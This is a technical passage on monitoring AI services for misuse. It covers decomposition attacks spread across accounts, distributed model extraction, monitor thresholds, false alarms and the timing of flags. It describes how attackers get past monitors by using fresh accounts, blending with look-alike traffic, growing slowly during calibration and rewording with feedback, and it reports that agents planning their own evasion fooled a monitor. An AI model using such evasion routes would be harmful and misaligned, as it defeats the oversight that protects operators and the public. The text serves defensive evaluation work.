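| Judge with descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% |
| Exact map, all users treated as one | 0% | 22.3% |
| Oracle that knows who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The ten policies exclude the oracle because no real service has its information. None of them provided useful protection within both limits. The best policy within the limits, the judge with a cumulative summary, stopped only 2.4% of attacks. The exact map stopped every attack when it treated all users as one person, but it made more than 22 times the permitted number of refusals. When it kept a separate record for each account, attackers with fresh accounts always succeeded.

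On types of task the defenses had not been tuned on, and with many look-alikes, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second. With only one look-alike per attacker request, the judge with a cumulative summary did better. Attacks against it succeeded 40% of the time with one attempt and 84% with five.

Five of the eight scoring methods had at least a 0.969 chance of ranking a request for part of a harmful task above an ordinary one, so misunderstood requests don't explain why the policies failed. But after the researchers removed a phrase that happened to appear in all the harmless look-alikes, the methods could barely tell the look-alikes from the attackers' requests, scoring between 0.49 and 0.54.

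These results are compatible with the gains that Brown and colleagues found. Brown and colleagues' harmless traffic was mostly ordinary coding and browsing, and the parts of an attack often resembled each other more than that traffic. Sun and colleagues created harmless requests for exactly the functions that the attackers needed. They also gave the clustering monitor only the requests, while the original monitor also uses the agents' sessions. Real traffic probably lies somewhere between the two tests, but neither study measures where.

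The 1% limit is also a choice. If only one in 1,000 harmless requests on a service is a look-alike, refusing 22.3% of look-alikes affects about 0.02% of harmless requests. An operator might accept that rate to prevent a very severe harm. But the refusals would fall on a small group of people, such as security professionals, who would find the service close to useless for part of their work.

### Accounts that ask alike

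Research on model copying shows the same limit in real chat data. A company can copy a rival's model by training its own on the rival's answers, and spread the questions over thousands of accounts so that no single account looks unusual. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) inserted simulated copying campaigns into weeks of real conversations to test whether a provider could detect them from the questions alone.

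The detectors look for groups of accounts whose questions are unusual in the same way. They caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%, while monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none. When each account mixed its questions with ordinary text, only one of the three main detectors still worked, catching 50% to 96%.

Ordinary users also ask alike, for instance when a class of students has the same homework. To be noticed, a campaign therefore has to look more unusual than every harmless group active in the same week. Suppose a harmless group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction π of weeks. A detector that catches the campaign with probability p also flags that group with probability p, so it raises false alarms in at least π × p of weeks. If the operator allows false alarms in a fraction α of weeks, then

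p ≤ α/π.

If a harmless group that is indistinguishable from a campaign is active in 20% of weeks, and false alarms are limited to 1% of weeks, no detector can catch the campaign in more than 5% of weeks. Khilar found that harmless teams testing a model from three or ten accounts set off one detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as real copying did.

If the campaign differs even slightly from harmless traffic, evidence accumulates over time. When the weekly scores are independent, the best possible test needs on average about ln(1/α)/D weeks, where α is the chance of a false alarm and D is the relative entropy, a measure of how much the campaign changes the distribution of the weekly score. (This D is unrelated to the one in the previous formula.) With α at 1% and D at 0.5, the test takes about nine weeks. That may be soon enough to limit the copying of a model, but it is far too slow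 for a cyberattack.

The simulated campaigns made up 14% to 50% of the accounts under observation. When they made up 2.5% or less, which is more realistic for a large service, no detector combined good recall with an acceptable false-alarm rate. When a campaign grew slowly during the weeks used to set the thresholds, its activity came to look normal, and the most robust detector's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%. Khilar therefore recommends that operators keep frozen copies of old traffic data for comparison.

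Two campaigns that Khilar takes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) show how much the difficulty varies. One ran more than 151 million exchanges through over 3,500 accounts in three months. Anthropic could link the accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt. The other relayed almost 300,000 requests from real customers through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. If such an account's traffic is statistically the same as that of the customers it serves, a monitor that reads only the questions cannot identify it.

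### What linkage costs

The missing information has to come from outside the text, usually from network addresses, payment details and device data. Linking even some of the accounts can be very useful. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found 96% to 100% of the full set, although this test assumed that the campaign's size was known and used thresholds fitted to the test data. An investigator who has linked a few accounts through payment records could use the content of those accounts' requests to look for the rest.

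Determined attackers can hide or fake these details, and collecting them reduces ordinary users' privacy. The service must keep records, often for months, that link people's conversations to their devices and bank cards, and anyone who steals those records or obtains them through a court learns a great deal about those people.

Identity checks make fresh accounts harder to obtain, but they also exclude people who lack documents or who have good reasons to remain anonymous, such as journalists and dissidents. Fees and deposits can exclude people too. A $20 deposit per account may keep a student away, while a state-sponsored group could easily afford the $1,000 needed for 50 accounts. Privacy-preserving credentials could reduce this exclusion by letting users prove that they hold a verified identity without revealing which one, and a service could still limit each person to a few accounts.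 But attackers can still recruit or pay other people to open accounts for them.

A service can also give established customers more freedom than new ones. This follows from the finding about recognizable groups, and customers don't have to provide documents. But the policy burdens honest new customers, and it protects much less if attackers can retry or prepare accounts long in advance.

Another option is to control what people can do with the answers. If an agent works only inside the operator's isolated environment, with tools limited to an approved purpose, its user has fewer chances to combine results elsewhere. Such restrictions are feasible for a company's internal agents but do little for a public chatbot, because anyone can copy its answers.

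Khilar suggests that the operator create new evidence by slowing down a suspected group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether the group's work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this test exposed every campaign that reassigned its work. It also flagged harmless teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time, slowed the service for innocent members of the group, and took twelve weeks.

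Monitoring across accounts reduces privacy even without identity data, because it compares strangers' conversations. Anthropic applies the same access controls to the summaries as to the original text. With the clustering monitor, a person's request can lead a model to read excerpts from other people's sessions, and what those people wrote can affect whether the service refuses the request. Someone who appeals such a refusal can't easily see the evidence without seeing other users' private text.

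These defenses cover only one company's service. Anthropic notes that it could see only the espionage group's use of Claude. If an attacker sends some requests to a competitor or runs an open model for some of the work, each provider has only part of the evidence. Companies can share signs of known campaigns, as Anthropic did with authorities and industry partners, but routinely pooling users' conversations would extend the loss of privacy to every customer of every participating service.

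## Setting thresholds and testing the whole defense

Overlapping windows, memories and cross-checks all add verdicts, and each extra verdict is another chance to flag a harmless document. A builder therefore has to set thresholds for the whole system and test all its parts together.

### False alarms across many windows

Under the OR rule, one wrong window is enough to flag a document. If a monitor wrongly flags each harmless window with probability f, and its errors in k windows are independent, it flags a harmless document with probability

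1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| False alarms per window | 64 windows (no overlap) | 127 windows (half-overlapping) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 47% | 72% |

Without overlap, a guard that wrongly flags one harmless window in a thousand will flag one harmless document in 16. To flag only 1% of harmless documents when each has 127 windows, it could wrongly flag only one window in about 12,600.

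These figures assume independence, which overlapping windows lack. With half-overlap, nearly every sentence appears in two windows, and a harmless sentence that sets off the guard in one will often set it off in the other. If all false alarms arose this way, going from 64 windows to 127 would leave the document rate near 6.2%. Distant windows also share an author, topic and format, so a crime novel may set off the guard in dozens of windows, while most documents never do. Depending on how the errors cluster, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per window can produce a document rate anywhere from 0.1% to 12.7% with 127 windows.

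For a given number of false positives, a detector blocks fewer agent tasks when those errors cluster in the same tasks. Liu ran detectors on 339 harmless tool outputs from 97 agent tasks and counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs. One ProtectAI detector flagged 3.5% of outputs and blocked 12.4% of tasks. Its successor flagged 30.1% of outputs and blocked 69.1% of tasks. Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged slightly more outputs, 31.9%, but blocked only 53.6% of tasks because more of its errors fell in the same tasks. Ranking these last two detectors by outputs flagged would give the wrong order for tasks blocked.

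### Thresholds for whole documents

The solution is to measure false alarms on whole documents. The builder collects n harmless documents, runs all the windows of each one through the monitor, and records only the highest score per document. To flag at most a share α of harmless documents, the builder sorts these n maximum scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold just above the one in position

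k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 documents and α = 1%, k is 990.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for a monitor that warns when an AI agent's run is heading for failure. The rule works because a new harmless document's maximum score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 maximum scores, if the document comes from the same kind of traffic as the others. In the example, its maximum exceeds the 990th score with probability at most 10 in 1,000. The windows can depend on each other in any way, since each maximum already reflects that dependence.

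The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set can produce somewhat more false alarms than the target. Huang and colleagues aimed for 10% false alarms and got 10.8% to 13.1% on one benchmark of customer-service tasks. The rule needs at least 99 calibration documents to guarantee a 1% false alarm rate, and at least 999 to guarantee 0.1%.

*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on image generators, compares this approach with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarms equally among the checks. With 127 windows and a 1% limit, each window may raise a false alarm about 0.008% of the time. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate within the limit however the windows' errors are related, but it is stricter than necessary when errors in neighboring windows coincide, so it lowers recall.

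The calibration documents have to resemble the real ones in length and format. Long documents have more windows, and therefore more chances of a high score, so each range of lengths may need its own threshold. Format can matter even more. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 0.5% of web pages in Liu's test, so a builder who calibrated it on web pages would not have expected it to flag 30.1% of tool outputs. Another detector gave its maximum score to a tool's message that a password had been updated.

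Monitors that give many harmless documents the highest possible score can't meet a strict false-positive limit. Pramod and colleagues tested three main monitor designs on two kinds of attack, using Gemma 4. At a 10% limit, five of the six combinations had a usable threshold, but at 2% only one did.

They also found that a configuration error can make a monitor look weak. With its default settings, Qwen3.6 used up its permitted output on reasoning before it gave a score, and the program recorded the lowest score instead. The chance that the monitor ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one fell from 0.967 to 0.500. The number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10, so counting them is an easy way to detect such errors.

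### When harm is rare

Even a low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms if almost everything the monitor reads is harmless. Let π be the share of documents that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate per document. The share of flags that are correct, the precision, is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose 100 of a million documents are harmful and the monitor has 80% recall. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 80 harmful documents and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. At the 6.2% rate in the first table, it flags about 62,000 harmless documents. A stricter threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless documents would still produce about 1,000 false alarms and would probably lower recall.

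*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector that had a 0.879 chance of ranking an attacked run above one without an attack, which many papers would present as a good result. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were attacks. If 0.1% of runs were attacks, 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

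Published precision figures are often based on much higher rates of harm. In *StepShield* (2026), where 8.1% of agent runs go wrong, a language-model judge with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate has a precision of about 60%. If one run in 1,000 went wrong, its precision would be 1.7%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes that 8% of requests are malicious, and even at that rate, no model it tests catches at least 75% of the harmful cases while keeping at least 70% of its flags correct.

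The mix of harmless documents also affects precision. The detectors of hijacked agents flagged harmless runs more often when they resembled attacks. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that experts usually judged a content-labeling model's false positives to be close to the policy line. A monitor will therefore have lower precision on a service with many borderline users, such as security researchers or crime writers, than on one without them, even if the amount of harm is the same.

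### A test for cuts and fragments

A program can test the overlap guarantee without a language model by inserting a 257-word marker passage at every possible starting position and checking that some window contains all of it. This catches off-by-one errors, a missing last window, and files that the system splits before it creates the windows.

Testing recall requires harmful passages in harmless text. For 512-word windows with a stride of 256, a builder could vary the following.

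| What to vary | Values | Weakness it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the span | 50, 257, 258, 400 and 600 words | Spans longer than the overlap covers, or longer than a window |
| Position relative to the boundaries | Every 32 words across one stride | Cuts through the decisive words |
| Number of fragments | 2, 3 and 5 | Checks that compare only pairs |
| Distance between fragments | 200, 2,000 and 20,000 words, and separate sessions | Memories that drop or fail to connect evidence |

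This gives 40 combinations for spans and 12 for fragments. The position has to be measured from the window boundaries, because measuring it as a fraction of the text, as Chen and colleagues did, shows the effect of dilution but not of a cut. Their practice of keeping every version of a passage on the same side of the split between tuning and test data is worth copying. Otherwise a builder might tune the system on a passage and then test it on the same passage with different filler.

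Each harmful document also needs a harmless version with the same topic and nearly the same words. For the family newsletter, the harmless version could mention the boathouse, Ana's birthday and the parking, but make clear that Ana is organizing the party herself. If a monitor flags both versions, it is detecting the topic rather than the secret. To label test data for agents, Liu replayed the same tool calls with and without a planted instruction and counted an output as harmful only if it differed from the clean one. A simple text search would have missed some cases because the software rearranged line breaks in the planted text.

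The builder should run the full test again with testers who know the window length, the stride and any fixed offset, and who choose the worst positions. If offsets are random, the testers should know how the system draws them but not the current draw. The drop in recall between the two runs measures how much the defense depends on secrecy. For spans that the overlap covers, only the span's position in its window should cause a drop. Testers should also know how the memory and escalation rules work, as the testers of the clustering monitor did.

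### Counting campaigns and interpreting zero misses

Testers should count success per campaign, meaning all of one attacker's attempts at one goal. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, a campaign of 20 independent attempts succeeds 18% of the time, so reporting only that 99% of attempts failed would understate the risk. The test should allow as many retries as the real system does, with the same feedback and account suspensions.

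A test with no misses doesn't prove that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 100 trials without a miss, the miss rate could still be about 3%, and after 300 it could be 1%. To show that at most 1% of campaigns succeed, a builder needs about 300 campaigns without a success, each including all its retries. Three hundred single attempts are not enough, because the miss rate per attempt could still be 1%, which would let about 18% of 20-attempt campaigns succeed. A hundred rewordings of one passage don't count as a hundred independent trials, because a monitor that recognizes one will probably recognize most of the others.

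By the same rule, a defense that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless test documents could still have a false-positive rate of 1%, or 10,000 false alarms per million harmless documents.

### Flags that come too early or too late

Recall counts a flag anywhere in a harmful conversation as a success, even if it comes after the damage is done. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues also measures when the flag comes. It has about 6,200 conversations between a user, an AI agent and the agent's tools, covering decomposition attacks and instructions planted in tool results.

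Most of the harmful conversations have a labeled harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it makes the tool call that carries out the overall goal. In one example, an agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so the harm window runs from message 25 to message 68. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls in the window. A first flag at message 14 is too early, and one at message 71 is too late.

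The table shows the results for decomposition attacks with Gemma 4 and at most 10% false positives. The first two columns of figures use the best threshold for each measure, chosen on the test data. For the last column, the researchers chose thresholds on a separate tenth of the harmless conversations and averaged the results over 500 random divisions.

| What the monitor does | Recall | Correctly timed | Correctly timed, threshold set beforehand |
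|---|---|---|---|
| Rates the agent's current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 32.7% |
| Rates the goal of the full history | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.5% |
| Reads the full history, rates the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 26.0% |
| Extracts quotes from the history, then judges only those | 93.2% | 49.5% | 35.9% |

The full-history monitor catches the most attacks, but its flags are the worst timed, and almost all the badly timed ones are early. Focusing the monitor on the agent's action or on extracted quotes improves the timing with little loss of recall. But with thresholds set beforehand, as a real operator must set them, the action-focused monitor does worse than the one that reads a single message, and extraction is only slightly better than that.

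Part of the full-history monitor's poor timing comes from the scoring rule. This monitor also rates user messages, and it often flags the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment, one message too early to get credit. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its ratings of the agent's messages, correctly timed flags rose from 16.6% to 41.0%. Of the 21 early flags they examined from three monitors, 18 were on preparatory steps, such as drafting a forged document, and only one was clearly unfounded. An operator who wants to prevent harm may well prefer early flags to later ones, but acting on them stops the agent before it has done anything wrong and would also stop users who have an innocent reason for the same steps.

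The labels are also somewhat uncertain. A language model labeled the message where each harmful commitment began, and a second model's label matched exactly in 67.5% of a 40-conversation sample.

The harm window for planted instructions is usually only two messages long. In these cases, the action-focused monitor timed 94.9% of its flags correctly, and the extraction monitor timed 90.0% correctly. The full-history monitor that rated the overall goal had no usable threshold.

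### Refusals as a control

The benchmark also includes 1,644 copies of harmful conversations that end with the agent refusing. Pramod and colleagues treat a conversation as harmless if the agent refuses at the first harmful step. At thresholds that flagged at most 10% of ordinary harmless conversations, the single-message monitor flagged 28% of these refusals, the action-focused monitor 47% and the full-history monitor 95%. The full-history monitor gave the refusal message an average suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10, apparently because the refusal mentions the harmful purpose.

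These flags are false alarms if the monitor is meant to stop harmful actions, because it interrupted an agent that was already behaving well. They are correct if the monitor is meant to find malicious users, since the users did make the harmful requests. An operator has to decide on the monitor's purpose before measuring false positives, because the choice can change the measured rate severalfold.

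### Deliberate adversaries

Pramod and colleagues warn that good results on their benchmark do not measure robustness to a deliberate adversary. The conversations are fixed, so nobody in them responds to the monitor.

In a small additional study, they had a language model reword harmful conversations that a monitor had caught. The model got up to five tries per conversation, with feedback after each failure, and a conversation counted as a success if any try got past the monitor. At a fixed threshold, 2 of 40 decomposition attacks got past the full-history monitor and none of 40 got past the action-focused one. By the formula above, zero successes in 40 is still consistent with a true success rate as high as about 7%. The rewording model also couldn't change what the agent did, only how the surrounding text described it.

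Agents that plan their own evasion do much better. Pramod and colleagues cite *SLEIGHT-Bench*, in which a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6, at a 1% false-positive rate, missed 20 of 40 attacks in all ten trials of each. Neither result measures how often a human user would succeed by adapting requests to a live agent and monitor.

### A budget for three layers

A layered design can extend the idea of Anthropic's cascade with overlapping windows and a memory. Suppose a service receives a million documents of 32,768 words, each in its own session, and 100 of them are harmful. A cheap guard reads every document in half-overlapping windows. A memory keeps ten 100-word excerpts from each session, and a better model reads them together at five times the guard's price per word. If either layer flags a document, a full-context monitor reads all of it at 20 times the guard's price. These prices and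 the detection rates below are illustrative assumptions.

The unit of cost is one reading of a document by the cheap guard.

| Layer | Share of documents | Calculation | Average cost per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping windows | 100% | 1.98 readings × 1 | 1.98 |
| Memory | 100% | 0.03 readings × 5 | 0.15 |
| Full-context monitor | 2% | 0.02 readings × 20 | 0.40 |
| Total | | | 2.53 |

Giving every document to the full-context monitor would raise the total to 20, about eight times as much. A real budget also has to include instructions, output and repeated sampling. Pramod and colleagues, for example, averaged five answers for each score from the monitors they ran on their own hardware.

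The operator sets the thresholds on whole documents so that the windows and the memory each escalate 1% of harmless documents. Together they escalate at most 2%, or about 20,000. If the full-context monitor flags 5% of those, human reviewers receive about 1,000 harmless documents. The operator must measure that 5% rate on escalated harmless documents. These are the ones that look most suspicious, so a rate measured on ordinary traffic would probably be too low.

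The harmful documents might fare as follows.

| Kind of harm | Documents | Escalated | Flagged at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans that fit in one window | 50 | 40 | 36 |
| Fragments within one document | 30 | 15 | 12 |
| Fragments sent from unlinked accounts | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 56 | 48 |

Reviewers would find 48 harmful documents among 1,048 flags, a precision of 4.6%. Precision would be far lower with the windows alone, which would raise 10,000 false alarms.

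### Misses that escalation can't repair

In this example, a perfect full-context monitor would catch only 56 harmful documents, up from 48, because the other 44 never reach it. A layered system's recall can't exceed the share of harmful documents that its first layers escalate.

Those 44 misses need different remedies. The guard received the ten missed spans whole but failed to detect them, so it needs better training or a lower threshold. The 15 missed sets of fragments look as ordinary as the newsletter's three sentences. The full-context monitor might have connected them, but nothing prompted the system to use it. Reading each of the 19 missed documents from unlinked accounts in full would not be enough, because the rest of the evidence is elsewhere.

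Escalating 10% of documents instead of 2% would raise the total cost from 2.53 to 4.13. It would help catch harmful documents that score slightly above average, but not those that look entirely ordinary. To catch those, the operator needs reasons to escalate other than suspicion, such as an agent's request to take an irreversible action.

Random checks work less well when harm is this rare. Sending 1% of the remaining documents to the full-context monitor would add about 0.2 to the cost and would include, on average, fewer than one of the 44. Even if the monitor never made a mistake, finding nothing in those 9,800 documents would be compatible with about 300 missed documents among the 980,000. An operator can learn more by planting test documents of each kind in the normal traffic and counting how many the first two layers escalate.
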